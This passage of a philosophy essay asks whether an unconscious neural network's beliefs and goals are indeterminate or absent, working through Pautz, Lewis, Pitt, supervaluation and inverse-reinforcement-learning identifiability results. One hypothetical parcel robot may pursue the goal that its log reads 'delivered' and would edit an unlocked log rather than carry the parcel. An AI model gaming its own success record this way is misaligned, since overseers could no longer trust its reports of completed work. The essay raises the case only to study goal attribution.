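Pautz has another example in which the candidates do not go together in this way. A brain state has the function of tracking blue in one species and yellow in another. A child with one parent from each species is born without eyes and later has a hallucination while in that state. The histories of the two species support blue and yellow equally. Engineers could create a similar case by combining the weights of two networks in which the same state tracked different colours, blue in one and yellow in the other. If only history counted, the new network's state would be indeterminate between the two colours, at least until the network had a history of its own.

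### Trading belief against desire

The strongest reason to think that content is wildly open is that we can often change what we say a system believes and make up for it by changing what we say it wants. In Pautz's example, a mechanism in Karl's brain makes him wave his arms when, and only when, there is a pile of exactly 167 shells. We could say that he believes there are 167 shells and wants to wave at piles of 167, or that he mistakenly believes there are 168 and wants to wave at piles of 168. Karl is conscious, but a pile of 167 shells looks just like a pile of 168, so his experience doesn't settle which interpretation is right. These two interpretations are close, but offsetting changes in the probabilities and values we assign can produce interpretations that differ much more.

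Suppose the greenhouse network sets its heaters each evening for a cold night, a warm night or something in between. On interpretation A, it gives cold and warm nights a probability of 0.5 each, and the right setting is worth 10 in either case. On interpretation B, it gives a cold night a probability of 0.2 and a warm night 0.8, but the right setting is worth 25 on a cold night and 6.25 on a warm one.

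| Setting | A: value if cold, if warm | A: expected value | B: value if cold, if warm | B: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for a cold night | 10, 0 | 5 | 25, 0 | 5 |
| for a warm night | 0, 10 | 5 | 0, 6.25 | 5 |
| compromise | 8, 4 | 6 | 20, 2.5 | 6 |

We get from A to B by multiplying every value on a cold night by 2.5 and every value on a warm night by 0.625. Each probability changes by the inverse factor, so the products stay the same, and so does the expected value of any setting we might add. The network therefore chooses the compromise on both interpretations. But it expects a warm night on B, whereas on A it expects one no more than a cold night. We could exclude B by requiring a healthy plant to be worth the same in any weather, but that would be an assumption about what the network values, which its choices cannot confirm.

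### What preferences leave open

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use a related trade-off to argue against the idea that physical facts determine belief. Lewis and Davidson hoped to work out an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences, relying on a theorem by Ethan Bolker for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, agents assign probabilities and values to propositions, and a proposition's value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can represent them by a probability function and a value function.

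Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that there is usually more than one such pair of functions, because preferences determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its value, with value measured from a neutral point of zero. They imagine an agent, Karla, who considers two possibilities. In both she will have a successful career, but in the first it will snow in London and in the second it will snow in Copenhagen. Karla may well think the second more likely. One pair of functions that fits all her preferences does make the second more likely, but another pair that also fits them all makes the first more likely.

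The greenhouse, for example, has three possible harvests. On the gloomy candidate interpretation, the network thinks the harvest will probably fail but doesn't mind much. On the hopeful one, it thinks failure is unlikely but would regard it as a disaster.

| Harvest | Gloomy: probability | Gloomy: value | Hopeful: probability | Hopeful: value | Product on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 0.2 | 6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
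| ordinary | 0.3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| failed | 0.5 | −3 | 0.125 | −12 | −1.5 |

The two candidates rank the three harvests, and combinations of them, in the same order. For example, the value of "very good or failed" is the sum of the two products divided by the sum of the two probabilities. It is about −0.43 on the gloomy candidate and −0.48 on the hopeful one, so on both it falls between an ordinary harvest and a failed one. Yet the most likely harvest on the gloomy candidate is the least likely on the hopeful one. By choosing other trades of this kind, we could give failure any probability between 0 and 0.75 without changing the network's preferences.

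A proposition's probability can change more when more is at stake. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that two admissible probabilities for a proposition must be close if its value is nearly neutral or its probability is nearly zero. In the table, the probability of an ordinary harvest changes much less than that of a failed one. The content is therefore most open for propositions whose values are furthest from neutral, which are also the ones we are most likely to ask about.

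Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that other decision theories do not solve the problem. Jeffrey's own theory would give a unique ranking of probabilities if the agent's preferences were unbounded, meaning that for everything it considered, there was something it wanted even more. But it is doubtful that people have such preferences, and it would be odd if nobody could have beliefs without them. Frank Ramsey's method relies on offering the agent bets, but we can't describe a bet to someone until we know what their words mean, and an interpreter couldn't get that information from physical facts.

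Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes, so they infer that this way of deriving it from physical facts fails, not that content is wildly open. They also set aside theories that appeal to experience. If we apply their argument to an unconscious network, we can't assume that it has definite beliefs. If only its preferences bear on what it believes, the gloomy and hopeful candidates are both admissible, and there is no fact about whether it expects the harvest to fail.

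Even then, the network would prefer a very good harvest to a failed one on both candidates. The trade-off leaves beliefs and strengths of desire wide open but does not change the order of preference. To make the network's goals equally open, we would also need to doubt what its preferences are about. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson support this doubt by noting that a preference for tea over coffee already has content, and that Lewis said little about how to find it in what he called "raw behaviour". We can't tell from the movement of a heater switch alone whether the network prefers healthy plants, green pixels or something else.

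### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that critics often attack a theory Lewis did not hold, and that one common myth concerns the role of theorems like Bolker's. On Elliott's reading, Lewis took decision theory to describe an ideal that people only roughly approach. "Near-enough" rationality, which leaves room for mistakes, is what makes something a believer. The fact that nobody meets the strict conditions of a theorem is therefore no objection to Lewis.

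Elliott also explains that Lewis assigned content to a whole system of beliefs and desires according to its causal role. He compares this to the way we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. A system's role includes how it changes in response to the senses as well as the behaviour it produces. This suggests a reply to the problem of the two harvest candidates, which Elliott does not discuss. The hopeful candidate makes the network's beliefs more reasonable if the network normally enters its present state after months of strong growth, while the gloomy one does so if that state normally follows months of disease.

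Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate a reply of this kind. They answer that to judge whether a belief is reasonable, we need to know the agent's evidence and how likely the agent took the belief to be given that evidence, and we start out knowing neither. This problem is serious if we have to discover beliefs one step at a time, but less serious if we compare complete interpretations, each of which specifies the network's evidence, how it learns from that evidence and what it wants. Many combinations that fit the network's choices tonight would then be poor explanations of how it came to make them.

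This defence is harder to use for an unconscious network than for Karl. Elliott says that people must mostly satisfy the standards of rationality "in light of the facts about their experiences and behaviour". The network has behaviour but no experiences, so we would have to use its sensor readings instead, and Pautz denies that these can replace experiences. Elliott also stresses that Lewis did not expect common-sense psychology to give definite answers in rare or unusual cases, since people developed it to explain and predict one another. It may not settle whether sensor readings are evidence for an unconscious machine. In that case, the network's beliefs would be indeterminate because the constraints are imprecise, even if each precise version selected a single interpretation.

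### A difference of degree

Tim Crane has made the milder claim that unconscious attitudes have contents, but less determinate ones than conscious thoughts have. For example, someone may distrust a colleague for months without thinking about it. Several descriptions may fit this attitude equally well, such as that the colleague is dishonest, is careless or will let people down. When the person finally thinks "He would lie to save himself", the thought is more specific than the attitude was.

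One reply to Crane is that conscious attitudes would then be indeterminate too. The words "He would lie to save himself" don't settle how much danger he would have to be in, or whether leaving something out would count as lying. Pautz makes a similar point about conscious thoughts in general. The thought that 68 plus 57 is 125 is precise, while the thought that democracy is in trouble is quite indeterminate, although we can be equally conscious of both. He thinks the difference comes from how we use the words and how natural the available meanings are.

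If the reply is right, consciousness does not separate determinate from indeterminate contents, and a network could have beliefs about sums that are more definite than our beliefs about democracy. Pautz would reject the claim about networks, because he thinks nothing understands a word like "167" without the capacity to experience numbers of things. Moreover, Crane's claim is about people, whose unconscious attitudes can become conscious thoughts. But if a network's states were only as indeterminate as a person's unspoken distrust of a colleague, their candidate contents would still be far more alike than a round thing and a saucer of mud.

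## The view that an unconscious system has no content to interpret

Some philosophers think that an unconscious network has no content, just as a stone has no beliefs. An interpreter of a stone has nothing to get right or wrong. We could let the stone's temperature stand for the number of rabbits in a field, but that would only be a code of ours. If the network is like the stone, its content is absent rather than indeterminate, because no interpretation of it is admissible, whereas indeterminate content would have more than one admissible interpretation.

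### Thoughts and codes for thoughts

Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, holds that thinking is a kind of experience and that the content of a thought is a feature of that experience, so a state without experience has no thought content. Unlike Graham, Horgan and Tienson's argument, Pitt's doesn't depend on how many interpretations the physical facts allow. On Pitt's view, even if only one interpretation fitted everything an unconscious system did, we could interpret the system as having thoughts, but it wouldn't have any. Pitt compares this to a system that can be interpreted as being in pain but isn't in pain.

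People seem to think unconsciously, for instance when they sleep on a problem and wake up with the answer. Pitt explains such cases by comparing them to photographs on a computer's hard drive. The drive contains only a code, not pictures. A suitable program can produce pictures from that code, and a different program could turn it into music. On Pitt's account, the sleeper's brain states are likewise codes for conscious thoughts and have no content of their own.

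Transitions between codes can match logical inferences even if the codes have no content. In Pitt's example, someone learns the logician's rule that an "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. At first they have to apply the rule deliberately. With practice, a brain state that codes for "the 'if' part is false" combines with one that codes for the rule to cause a state that codes for "the sentence is true". The conscious thought that the sentence is true then simply occurs to them. Conscious thinking built this mechanism, but the mechanism now depends only on the codes' physical properties.

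If this is right, a network's reliable reasoning is no evidence that its states have content. There would also be less reason to attribute content to the network than to the sleeper, whose states code for thoughts because they can give rise to conscious ones. The greenhouse network's states never give rise to any conscious thought of its own, and the thoughts that a language model's text produces are the reader's.

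Pitt denies only that unconscious states have determinate content that someone could think or judge to be true. He concedes that they may carry information and may have "intentionality" in some sense. A state of the greenhouse network could therefore carry information about leaves, and someone who counts this information as content would say that the state has indeterminate content rather than none.

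Pitt also considers whether there could be experience without consciousness. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess far better than chance whether a light has flashed there. Pitt finds this suggestive but not conclusive, and prefers the account on which unconscious states are codes. Even if unconscious experience exists, it would not give our network content, because we have stipulated that the network has no experience of any kind.

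### Borrowed content

Other philosophers who connect thought with consciousness have tried to keep unconscious beliefs. Pitt discusses several of them and thinks their compromises fail.

Galen Strawson holds that only beings with experience have content in the original sense, but that some of their unconscious states can have it too. In 2010 he suggested that such a state gets its content from its history, because conscious thinking helped form the disposition now at work. Pitt objects that such a history either leaves the state's present nature unchanged, and so gives it no content, or gives it some unconscious property that is enough for content. In the second case, content would not need consciousness.

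According to Uriah Kriegel, an unconscious state has a certain content if it is disposed to make an ideal, conscious interpreter attribute that content to it. The interpreter need not exist. Pitt points out that possible interpreters, in various conditions, might attribute different and even inconsistent contents to the same state. Kriegel would then have to say either that no fact settles which of these contents the state has or that its content is a very long disjunction of them.

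In *The mental lives of zombies*, Smithies (2012) rejects the claim that all content depends on consciousness, and instead connects consciousness with rationality. On his account, as Pitt describes it, an unconscious belief has its content because it disposes the person to make a conscious judgement with the same content. The states that computational theories of the mind describe can carry information without this link to conscious judgement, but they are not beliefs, because we can't assess them as rational or irrational.

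Horgan and Graham consider working out the contents of a person's unconscious states by using the conscious ones as fixed points, but an unconscious network has no conscious states to use. Horgan and Graham also consider the view that unconscious states carry only indeterminate information and that we treat them as if they had definite content. Pitt replies that as-if content is not content, in the same way that as-if colour is not colour.

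None of these philosophers is writing about neural networks, so the last column below applies their views to a new case.

| | Unconscious belief of a conscious person | State of an unconscious network |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | a code for a thought, without thought content | no thought content, but perhaps information |
| Strawson | content from a conscious history | no content |
| Kriegel | content from possible interpreters | content from possible interpreters |
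| Smithies | content from the conscious judgements it can cause | perhaps information, but not a belief |

Kriegel's view allows the network the most content, but that content might be extremely indeterminate if ideal interpreters could disagree as much as Pitt suspects.

### Can we supervalue something that has no meaning?

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, deny that a sentence is true as it stands just because it is true however we fill its gaps.

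Suppose Al has hair on one ninth of his head, and there is no fact about whether a man with that much hair is bald. Fodor and Lepore argue that no discovery could change this, so part of the meaning of "bald" is that such a man is a borderline case. If we make the word precise, so that Al is either bald or not bald, we change its meaning. "Al is bald or Al is not bald" may be true on every precise version of the word, but the sentence is then no longer about baldness.

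One reply is that we are free to stipulate that Al is bald. Fodor and Lepore answer that counting as something is different from being it, since a school lunch programme can count ketchup as a vegetable without making it one. Fine replies that making a word more precise keeps its meaning if it preserves every settled truth and falsehood. Fodor and Lepore disagree, and give the example of a calendar reform. Skipping a day, so that the third of next month is a Tuesday instead of a Monday, changes which days are Tuesdays but not what "Tuesday" means. Adopting a six-day week in which Wednesday follows Monday changes what the names of the days mean.

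A supporter of supervaluation can give the better answer that "It is indeterminate whether Al is bald" is a claim about all the precise versions taken together, so it is true on each of them, including those on which Al is bald. This preserves the truth about meaning that Fodor and Lepore want to protect. It also means that the odd-sounding claim "Al is bald, and it is indeterminate whether he is" is true on some versions, but the claim is not supertrue, because it isn't true on all of them.

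Fodor and Lepore's argument is weakest for words like Newton's "mass". If Newton's physics had been correct, a single quantity would have fitted both of his central beliefs, so the indeterminacy comes from the way the world is, not from the word's meaning. They themselves find supervaluation most appealing for gaps of this kind, such as the one in "The present king of France is male." Newton's use of "mass" also connected it to two real quantities. When a body has less than 2 kg of each quantity, we can explain why "Its mass is under 2 kg" is true without inventing a referent.

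The argument is much stronger for a mark that has no referents, such as a squiggle that a wave leaves in the sand. We could list every content the squiggle might have had and note that "squiggle or not squiggle" is true on each one. But "or" and "not" are our words, and the squiggle contributes nothing. Fodor and Lepore ask what would then stop us from doing the same with tables and chairs. They make a similar point about "The man who is taller than himself is Russian." If we give this sentence arbitrary truth values, longer sentences that contain it keep only their logical form.

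If we gave a network without content an empty admissible set, every attribution to it would be supertrue, as we saw earlier. If we instead admitted every possible assignment of contents, we would be treating the network like the squiggle and counting truths of logic as facts about what it thinks. It is better to describe the network as we describe the stone. It has no goals, so it is false that it wants healthy plants and true that it does not want them.

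### Judging reasoning without truth values

A thinker might also reason logically with thoughts that are neither true nor false. Camp (2002) defends this possibility in *Confusion*. His main example is Fred, who has an ant colony with two big ants and takes them to be one ant called "Charley". On Field's account, "Charley" would partially denote each ant, and "Charley is an ant" would be true because it is true of each. Camp assigns no truth value even to that sentence. MacFarlane explains in *The Logic of Confusion* that, for Camp, when we call Fred confused we are taking a position on how to judge his reasoning, not describing his state of mind. For example, we should not accuse him of switching between two meanings of "Charley".

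To judge Fred's arguments, Camp imagines two advisers, Sam and Sal, who investigate different ants. For each simple sentence, we record whether either adviser says yes and whether either says no. In a valid argument, if every premise has a yes, so does the conclusion, and if none of the premises has a no, the conclusion doesn't either.

MacFarlane finds a problem with how Camp extends this to longer sentences. Suppose Sam's ant is in the tunnel and Sal's is at the food. "Charley is in the tunnel" and "Charley is at the food" then each get one yes and one no. Both advisers would reject the claim that Charley is in the tunnel and at the food, but Camp's rules also give it a yes and a no, because they combine the records without regard to which adviser gave each answer. Field's definition makes the claim false, as it did the conjunction of Newton's two beliefs about mass.

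MacFarlane suggests instead calling an argument valid if it preserves truth from each of two perspectives, one in which Fred refers to the first ant and one in which he refers to the second. This keeps all of classical logic without making Fred's sentences true or false outright. MacFarlane also doubts that confusion is only a matter of how we should judge someone, because it is a fact about Fred's mind that he has something like a single mental file that receives information from two ants.

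We could use either method to assess a network's reasoning without deciding whether its states are true. But both methods need something for the perspectives to differ about. Sam and Sal have two ants to examine; if they had to investigate the squiggle in the sand instead, they couldn't answer yes or no to any question. Camp avoids saying that "Charley" partly refers to each ant, yet his test of Fred's reasoning still depends on there being two ants.

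### Meaningless sentences and empty states

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's sentences have no meaning because the model lacks the right intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, which suggests that her intention determines which kind of bat the statement is about.

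They add that marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, since infinitely many possible languages could use them. A speaker therefore needs attitudes that connect her words to particular conventions. Those attitudes need not be deliberate. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak. This condition is stated without reference to experience, so an unconscious system of the right design might meet it.

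Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the sentences language models produce are not meaningful. A model breaks text into fragments that often don't match units of meaning, and it gives each fragment a numerical code, which is the same for "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment. It learns to predict the next fragment. Readers find its sentences meaningful because they treat them as if a competent speaker had produced them, much as they might read an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that we can learn from it.

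Hattiangadi and Schoubye's bat example supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. If a model has no intentions, perhaps nothing settles whether its sentence is about the animal or the piece of equipment. But if one of each were stuck in the window, the sentence would be true on both interpretations, and so supertrue. To show that the sentence is meaningless and not just indeterminate, they need their more general claim that, without intentions, nothing connects the model's marks to English.

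Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject that claim. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The answer is false, not meaningless, although the contestant never intended to use the word "rats". According to Stone and Stojnić, the contestant's word is "rats" because of the process that selected it from the contestant's mental vocabulary and the history that connects this vocabulary to other speakers.

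They think language models have a similar process. Older models gave each word one fixed code, but current ones also compute representations that depend on the surrounding text. Training pushes the representation of "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" are nearby, and in another when words like "din" are. This answers the point about "bat" well. The slip of the tongue is less decisive, because the contestant still intended to speak English. It shows that a word can keep its meaning when the speaker intended a different one, but not that it could have meaning if the speaker had no intentions at all.

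Stone and Stojnić also distinguish what a sentence means from what the system producing it means, and they defend only the first. A railway station's automatic display can correctly announce that a train is late without believing it. Likewise, a language model's sentence "A rabbit is near" could have its ordinary truth conditions even if none of the model's internal states had any content. The greenhouse network produces no sentences, so their argument about outputs doesn't establish whether its states represent leaves.

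Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave room for some content in a model's internal states. They say that if a model has any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical relations between fragments of text, not about bats. Pitt is stricter about both states and sentences. He holds that even a sentence in a book does not literally have meaning, and that only our experience of reading it does.

### Attributions that say something about the network

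Suppose the greenhouse network's content is highly indeterminate, and every candidate interpretation gives it some goal, but only some make healthy plants the goal. We can compare this with the view that the network has no content.

| Attribution | Wildly open content | No content |
|---|---|---|
| It has a goal | true | false |
| It wants healthy plants | indeterminate | false |
| It does not want healthy plants | indeterminate | true |
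| It wants healthy plants or it does not | true | true |

The last attribution is also true of a stone, so it can't help us decide between the two views. "It has a goal" may be more useful, unless it is supertrue only because we refused to count any assignment without a goal as an interpretation. An attribution is substantive only if facts about the network, and not just logic or our definition of a candidate interpretation, exclude every assignment on which it would be false.

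The gloomy and hopeful interpretations of the greenhouse network both assign it a preference for a very good harvest over a failed one. If the network's choices rule out every candidate with the opposite preference, then "It prefers a very good harvest to a failed one" is both supertrue and substantive, and the network is not like the stone. But if the same choices are about green pixels or saucers of mud under some candidates, this attribution is not supertrue, and "It wants something" might be all that is left. If an interpretation that assigns no goals fits the facts equally well, even that is indeterminate.

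Pitt would not accept the preference for a good harvest as evidence of thought. On his view, the network's choices could only narrow down how we may interpret it, and even if they ruled out every interpretation but one, that would not give the network a desire.

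## How much disagreement among candidates a goal attribution can survive

A robot carries parcels from the front door of an office to a desk with a lamp on it. When a parcel reaches the desk, a sensor changes the robot's log entry to "delivered". The robot's network is unconscious by stipulation, and it has three candidate goals: that the parcel is on the desk, that it is by the lamp, and that the log reads "delivered". An ordinary delivery achieves all three.

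We can compare the candidates by changing the office. The robot can't move furniture, but someone else might move the desk and lamp together to another room, or move only the lamp to a window. Someone might also leave the log unlocked, so that the robot could edit it more easily than it could carry a parcel.

| Situation | Best act if the goal is the desk | Best act if the goal is the lamp | Best act if the goal is the log | Same act? |
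|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | carry parcel to desk | carry parcel to desk | carry parcel to desk | yes |
| desk and lamp in another room | carry parcel to that room | carry parcel to that room | carry parcel to that room | yes |
| lamp alone at the window | carry parcel to desk | carry parcel to window | carry parcel to desk | no |
| log easy to edit | carry parcel to desk | carry parcel to desk | edit the log | no |

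If the robot would always follow the lamp to the window, the other two goals would not be candidates, because dispositions bear on content. So we must also suppose that its behaviour in the last two situations varies, with no pattern that favours any one goal.

"It wants the parcel on the desk" is true on one candidate and false on the other two, so it is indeterminate. One candidate on which it was false would have been enough to make it so. Coarser claims can still be supertrue. On an ordinary day, it is supertrue that the robot can get what it wants by carrying the parcel to the desk, and the same holds when the desk and lamp are in another room. When the lamp is at the window, we can still say that throwing the parcel in the bin would not get the robot what it wants.

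### Three measures of disagreement

The number of goals in an admissible set can be a poor measure of how much they disagree. Suppose we replace the desk goal with a thousand goals that differ only in how close the parcel must be to the middle of the desk, from 20.01 cm to 30 cm in steps of a tenth of a millimetre. The robot can always put the parcel exactly in the middle. The set now has 1,002 members, but the last column of the table doesn't change. The chess program's set has only two members, but they are the opposite goals of winning and losing.

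We could instead measure the distance between the two members that differ most. AI researchers often represent a goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. This measure distinguishes the chess program's two goals from the thousand desk goals. But one unusual member can determine the result, and we can't learn from it which questions the members disagree about.

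A third measure is the share of questions on which all the candidates agree. For the robot's best act, this is two out of four. The share depends on which questions we include, and adding a hundred ordinary days on which the candidates agree would raise it to 102 out of 104. We could weight each situation by how often it occurs, but a rare situation can be the one we care about most. This is still the most useful of the three measures, because a goal attribution is an answer to a question, but we have to decide what we want to know before we measure.

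### Which questions the candidates can answer together

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this dependence on purpose precise. They study programs that infer a reward function from data, such as demonstrations by an expert. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even if the data are unlimited. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the answer that R gives to some question. The data are sufficient for the question if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

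f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If f stands for all the facts that bear on a network's content, this is also the condition for the question to have a determinate answer. Skalse and colleagues assume that one reward function is the true one, so their problem is underdetermination. We apply their condition to a case in which there may be no true one.

They show that most kinds of data are enough if we only want to know the best behaviour in the same environment. For example, suppose the robot gets 10 points when the parcel reaches the desk, and each step of delay reduces the value of later points by a tenth. The robot takes one step from the door to the hall and another to the desk, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points at the start. A second reward function also adds 4.5 points for going from the door into the hall and subtracts 5 for leaving the hall. The trip is then worth 4.5 +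 0.9 × (10 − 5), which is again 9. Going into the hall and straight back out is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The second function seems to make entering the hall valuable in itself, but nothing the robot does in this building could be evidence for one function over the other.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such functions can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the second function gives its 4.5 points for pushing through the door, wherever that leads. Someone installs a faulty revolving door that always returns the robot to where it started. Going round for ever is worth 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 points on the second function, so the robot should never leave the door. The first function gives no points for going round, so the robot should look for a side entrance.

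Behaviour narrows down the goal even less when acts have uncertain results. Suppose a chute delivers half of the parcels to the desk and drops the rest on the floor. If only the average reward affects behaviour, then 10 points for the desk and 0 for the floor produces the same behaviour as 0 and 10, or 100 and −90. If someone repairs the chute so that every parcel reaches the desk, using it is worth 10 points on the first version, 0 on the second and 100 on the third. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment works differently from the old one, a reward function that fits all the old data can give any average reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an act leads as well as on the act itself.

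Despite these results, we can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions hold on every reward function that fits the data, as ours about moving the desk and lamp together does. They also cite a proof that we can identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by observing it in two environments that work differently enough. This could settle which goal a robot has if it behaves consistently in both, but it would not help with our robot, which behaves inconsistently in exactly the situations that would distinguish its candidate goals.

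### What the disagreement costs

The condition of Skalse and colleagues is pass-or-fail, and a question fails if any candidate gives a different answer, however small the difference. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much we could lose by acting on the wrong candidate.

Suppose the robot breaks down while the lamp is at the window, and a colleague wants to finish the delivery in the way that best serves the robot's goal. On each candidate, achieving the goal earns 10 points. Carrying the parcel subtracts 1 point, and putting the lamp back on the desk subtracts 2. The table shows how many points each choice falls short of the best available one.

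| What the colleague does | Loss if the goal is the desk | Loss if the goal is the lamp | Loss if the goal is the log | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries parcel to desk | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| carries parcel to window | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| puts lamp back and carries parcel to desk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that is the third choice, even though it is not the best under any single candidate. Similarly, they find that when the task is to choose one reward function to represent the whole set, the safest choice may be a function outside the set.

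This method also shows that the same disagreement among candidates can be minor for one purpose and serious for another. If the log is easy to edit, the candidates differ on which act is best, but the colleague can achieve all three goals by carrying the parcel to the desk. The worst loss is only 1, the effort that editing the log would have saved. The disagreement is serious for someone who needs to know whether the robot itself will deliver the parcel.

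### Preferences that every candidate shares

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, drop this assumption and keep the others. They prove that we can then represent the agent's preferences by a set of utility functions. One gamble is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

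We can use this unanimity rule to work out what the robot determinately prefers. Under each candidate goal, an outcome has a utility of 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 otherwise.

| Outcome | Desk goal | Lamp goal | Log goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. parcel on desk with lamp, log reads "delivered" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. parcel on desk, lamp at window, log reads "delivered" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C. parcel by lamp at window, log blank | 0 | 1 | 0 |
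| D. parcel at door, log edited | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E. parcel at door, log blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot determinately prefers A to everything else, B to D, and everything else to E. It has no determinate preference between B and C, which is different from being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, a slight improvement to B, such as saving a little battery power, would make it prefer B. But the improved B would still be worse than C on the lamp goal, so the robot would not determinately prefer it.

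A ranking of gambles can be determinate even when the ranking of their outcomes is not. A coin toss between B and C has an expected utility of 0.5 on all three goals, and so does a coin toss between A and E. The robot is therefore determinately indifferent between the two tosses, even though its ranking of B and C is indeterminate.

According to Dubra and colleagues, the set of utility functions is not strictly unique. We can add any weighted average of its members without changing the preferences, because if two functions both rank one gamble above another, so does every weighted average of them. There are infinitely many such averages, which is another reason not to measure disagreement by counting candidates.

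### The opposite goal

All of this assumes that the robot chooses the best means to its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about people's preferences without assuming that they are rational. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. We can observe only the behaviour, p(R).

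For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. In particular, every planner p has a negative, −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with the opposite one, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). For example, a person who wants the opposite of what we thought, and who always chooses the worst means to it, will behave exactly as we expected.

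The opposite of the desk goal is to have the parcel anywhere but on the desk. If the robot has this opposite goal but always chooses the worst option for achieving it, it carries the parcel to the desk in all four situations. If we add the opposites of all three goals to the set, each with the same worst-option rule, the candidates still agree about what the robot will do in the same two situations as before. But the greatest distance between candidates is now 1, and we can no longer say that the robot prefers a completed delivery to a parcel left at the door.

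Someone who only wants to predict the robot doesn't need to know whether it has a given goal or the opposite one, but the colleague who wants to finish its work does. On an ordinary day, carrying the parcel to the desk is worth 9 and leaving it at the door is worth 0. If the goal is reversed, the values are −9 and 0. Whichever the colleague chooses, the worst loss is 9. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 4.5, half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that someone who knows nothing about the reward function can't guarantee doing better than half.

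We cannot exclude the opposite goal for being a more complicated explanation, because the two explanations are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can turn a program for one pair of planner and reward function into a program for the opposite pair by adding two minus signs. The simplest explanations are not sensible either. One is a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the behaviour we observed. Another is a reward function that gives a point for doing whatever the person does.

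A sensible account of human choices would be much longer. For instance, people who have just seen an irrelevant number may pay more or less for something because of it, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which we can't get from observation alone.

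Lewis's rationalization principle is an assumption of this kind. It requires an agent's beliefs and desires to give good reasons for what it does, so it excludes a robot that always chooses the worst option for its own goals. The principle is easy to defend because choosing means that promote a goal seems to be part of having one. Many route-planning programs calculate the length of each route and take the shortest. We could describe such a program as wanting long routes and always failing to get them, but that would be a perverse way of saying it wants short ones. People sometimes act against their own goals, but this robot would do so every time.

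The principle does not exclude every opposite goal. We could reverse the robot's beliefs along with its goal, as with the chess program's losing interpretation. The robot would then want the parcel off the desk and believe that its trips achieve this. If Pautz is right that camera recordings are not evidence for a system without experience, there may be no fact about whether the robot wants the parcel on the desk or off it, even though we can predict where the parcel will end up.

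### When the candidates share a goal but not a belief

Candidates can also agree about a system's goal and disagree about what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system knows exactly how well each one works for its current patients. It will next treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of how the treatments work fit everything observed so far.

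| Model the system might have | Present patients: treatment 0 | Present patients: treatment 1 | With the second drug: treatment 0 | With the second drug: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 40% recover | 60% recover | 20% recover | 80% recover |
| second | 40% recover | 60% recover | 80% recover | 40% recover |

On both models, the system wants patients to recover and chooses treatment 1 for its present patients. For the new patients, it chooses treatment 1 on the first model and treatment 0 on the second. So an attribution can be determinately right about the goal without letting us predict what the system will do next.

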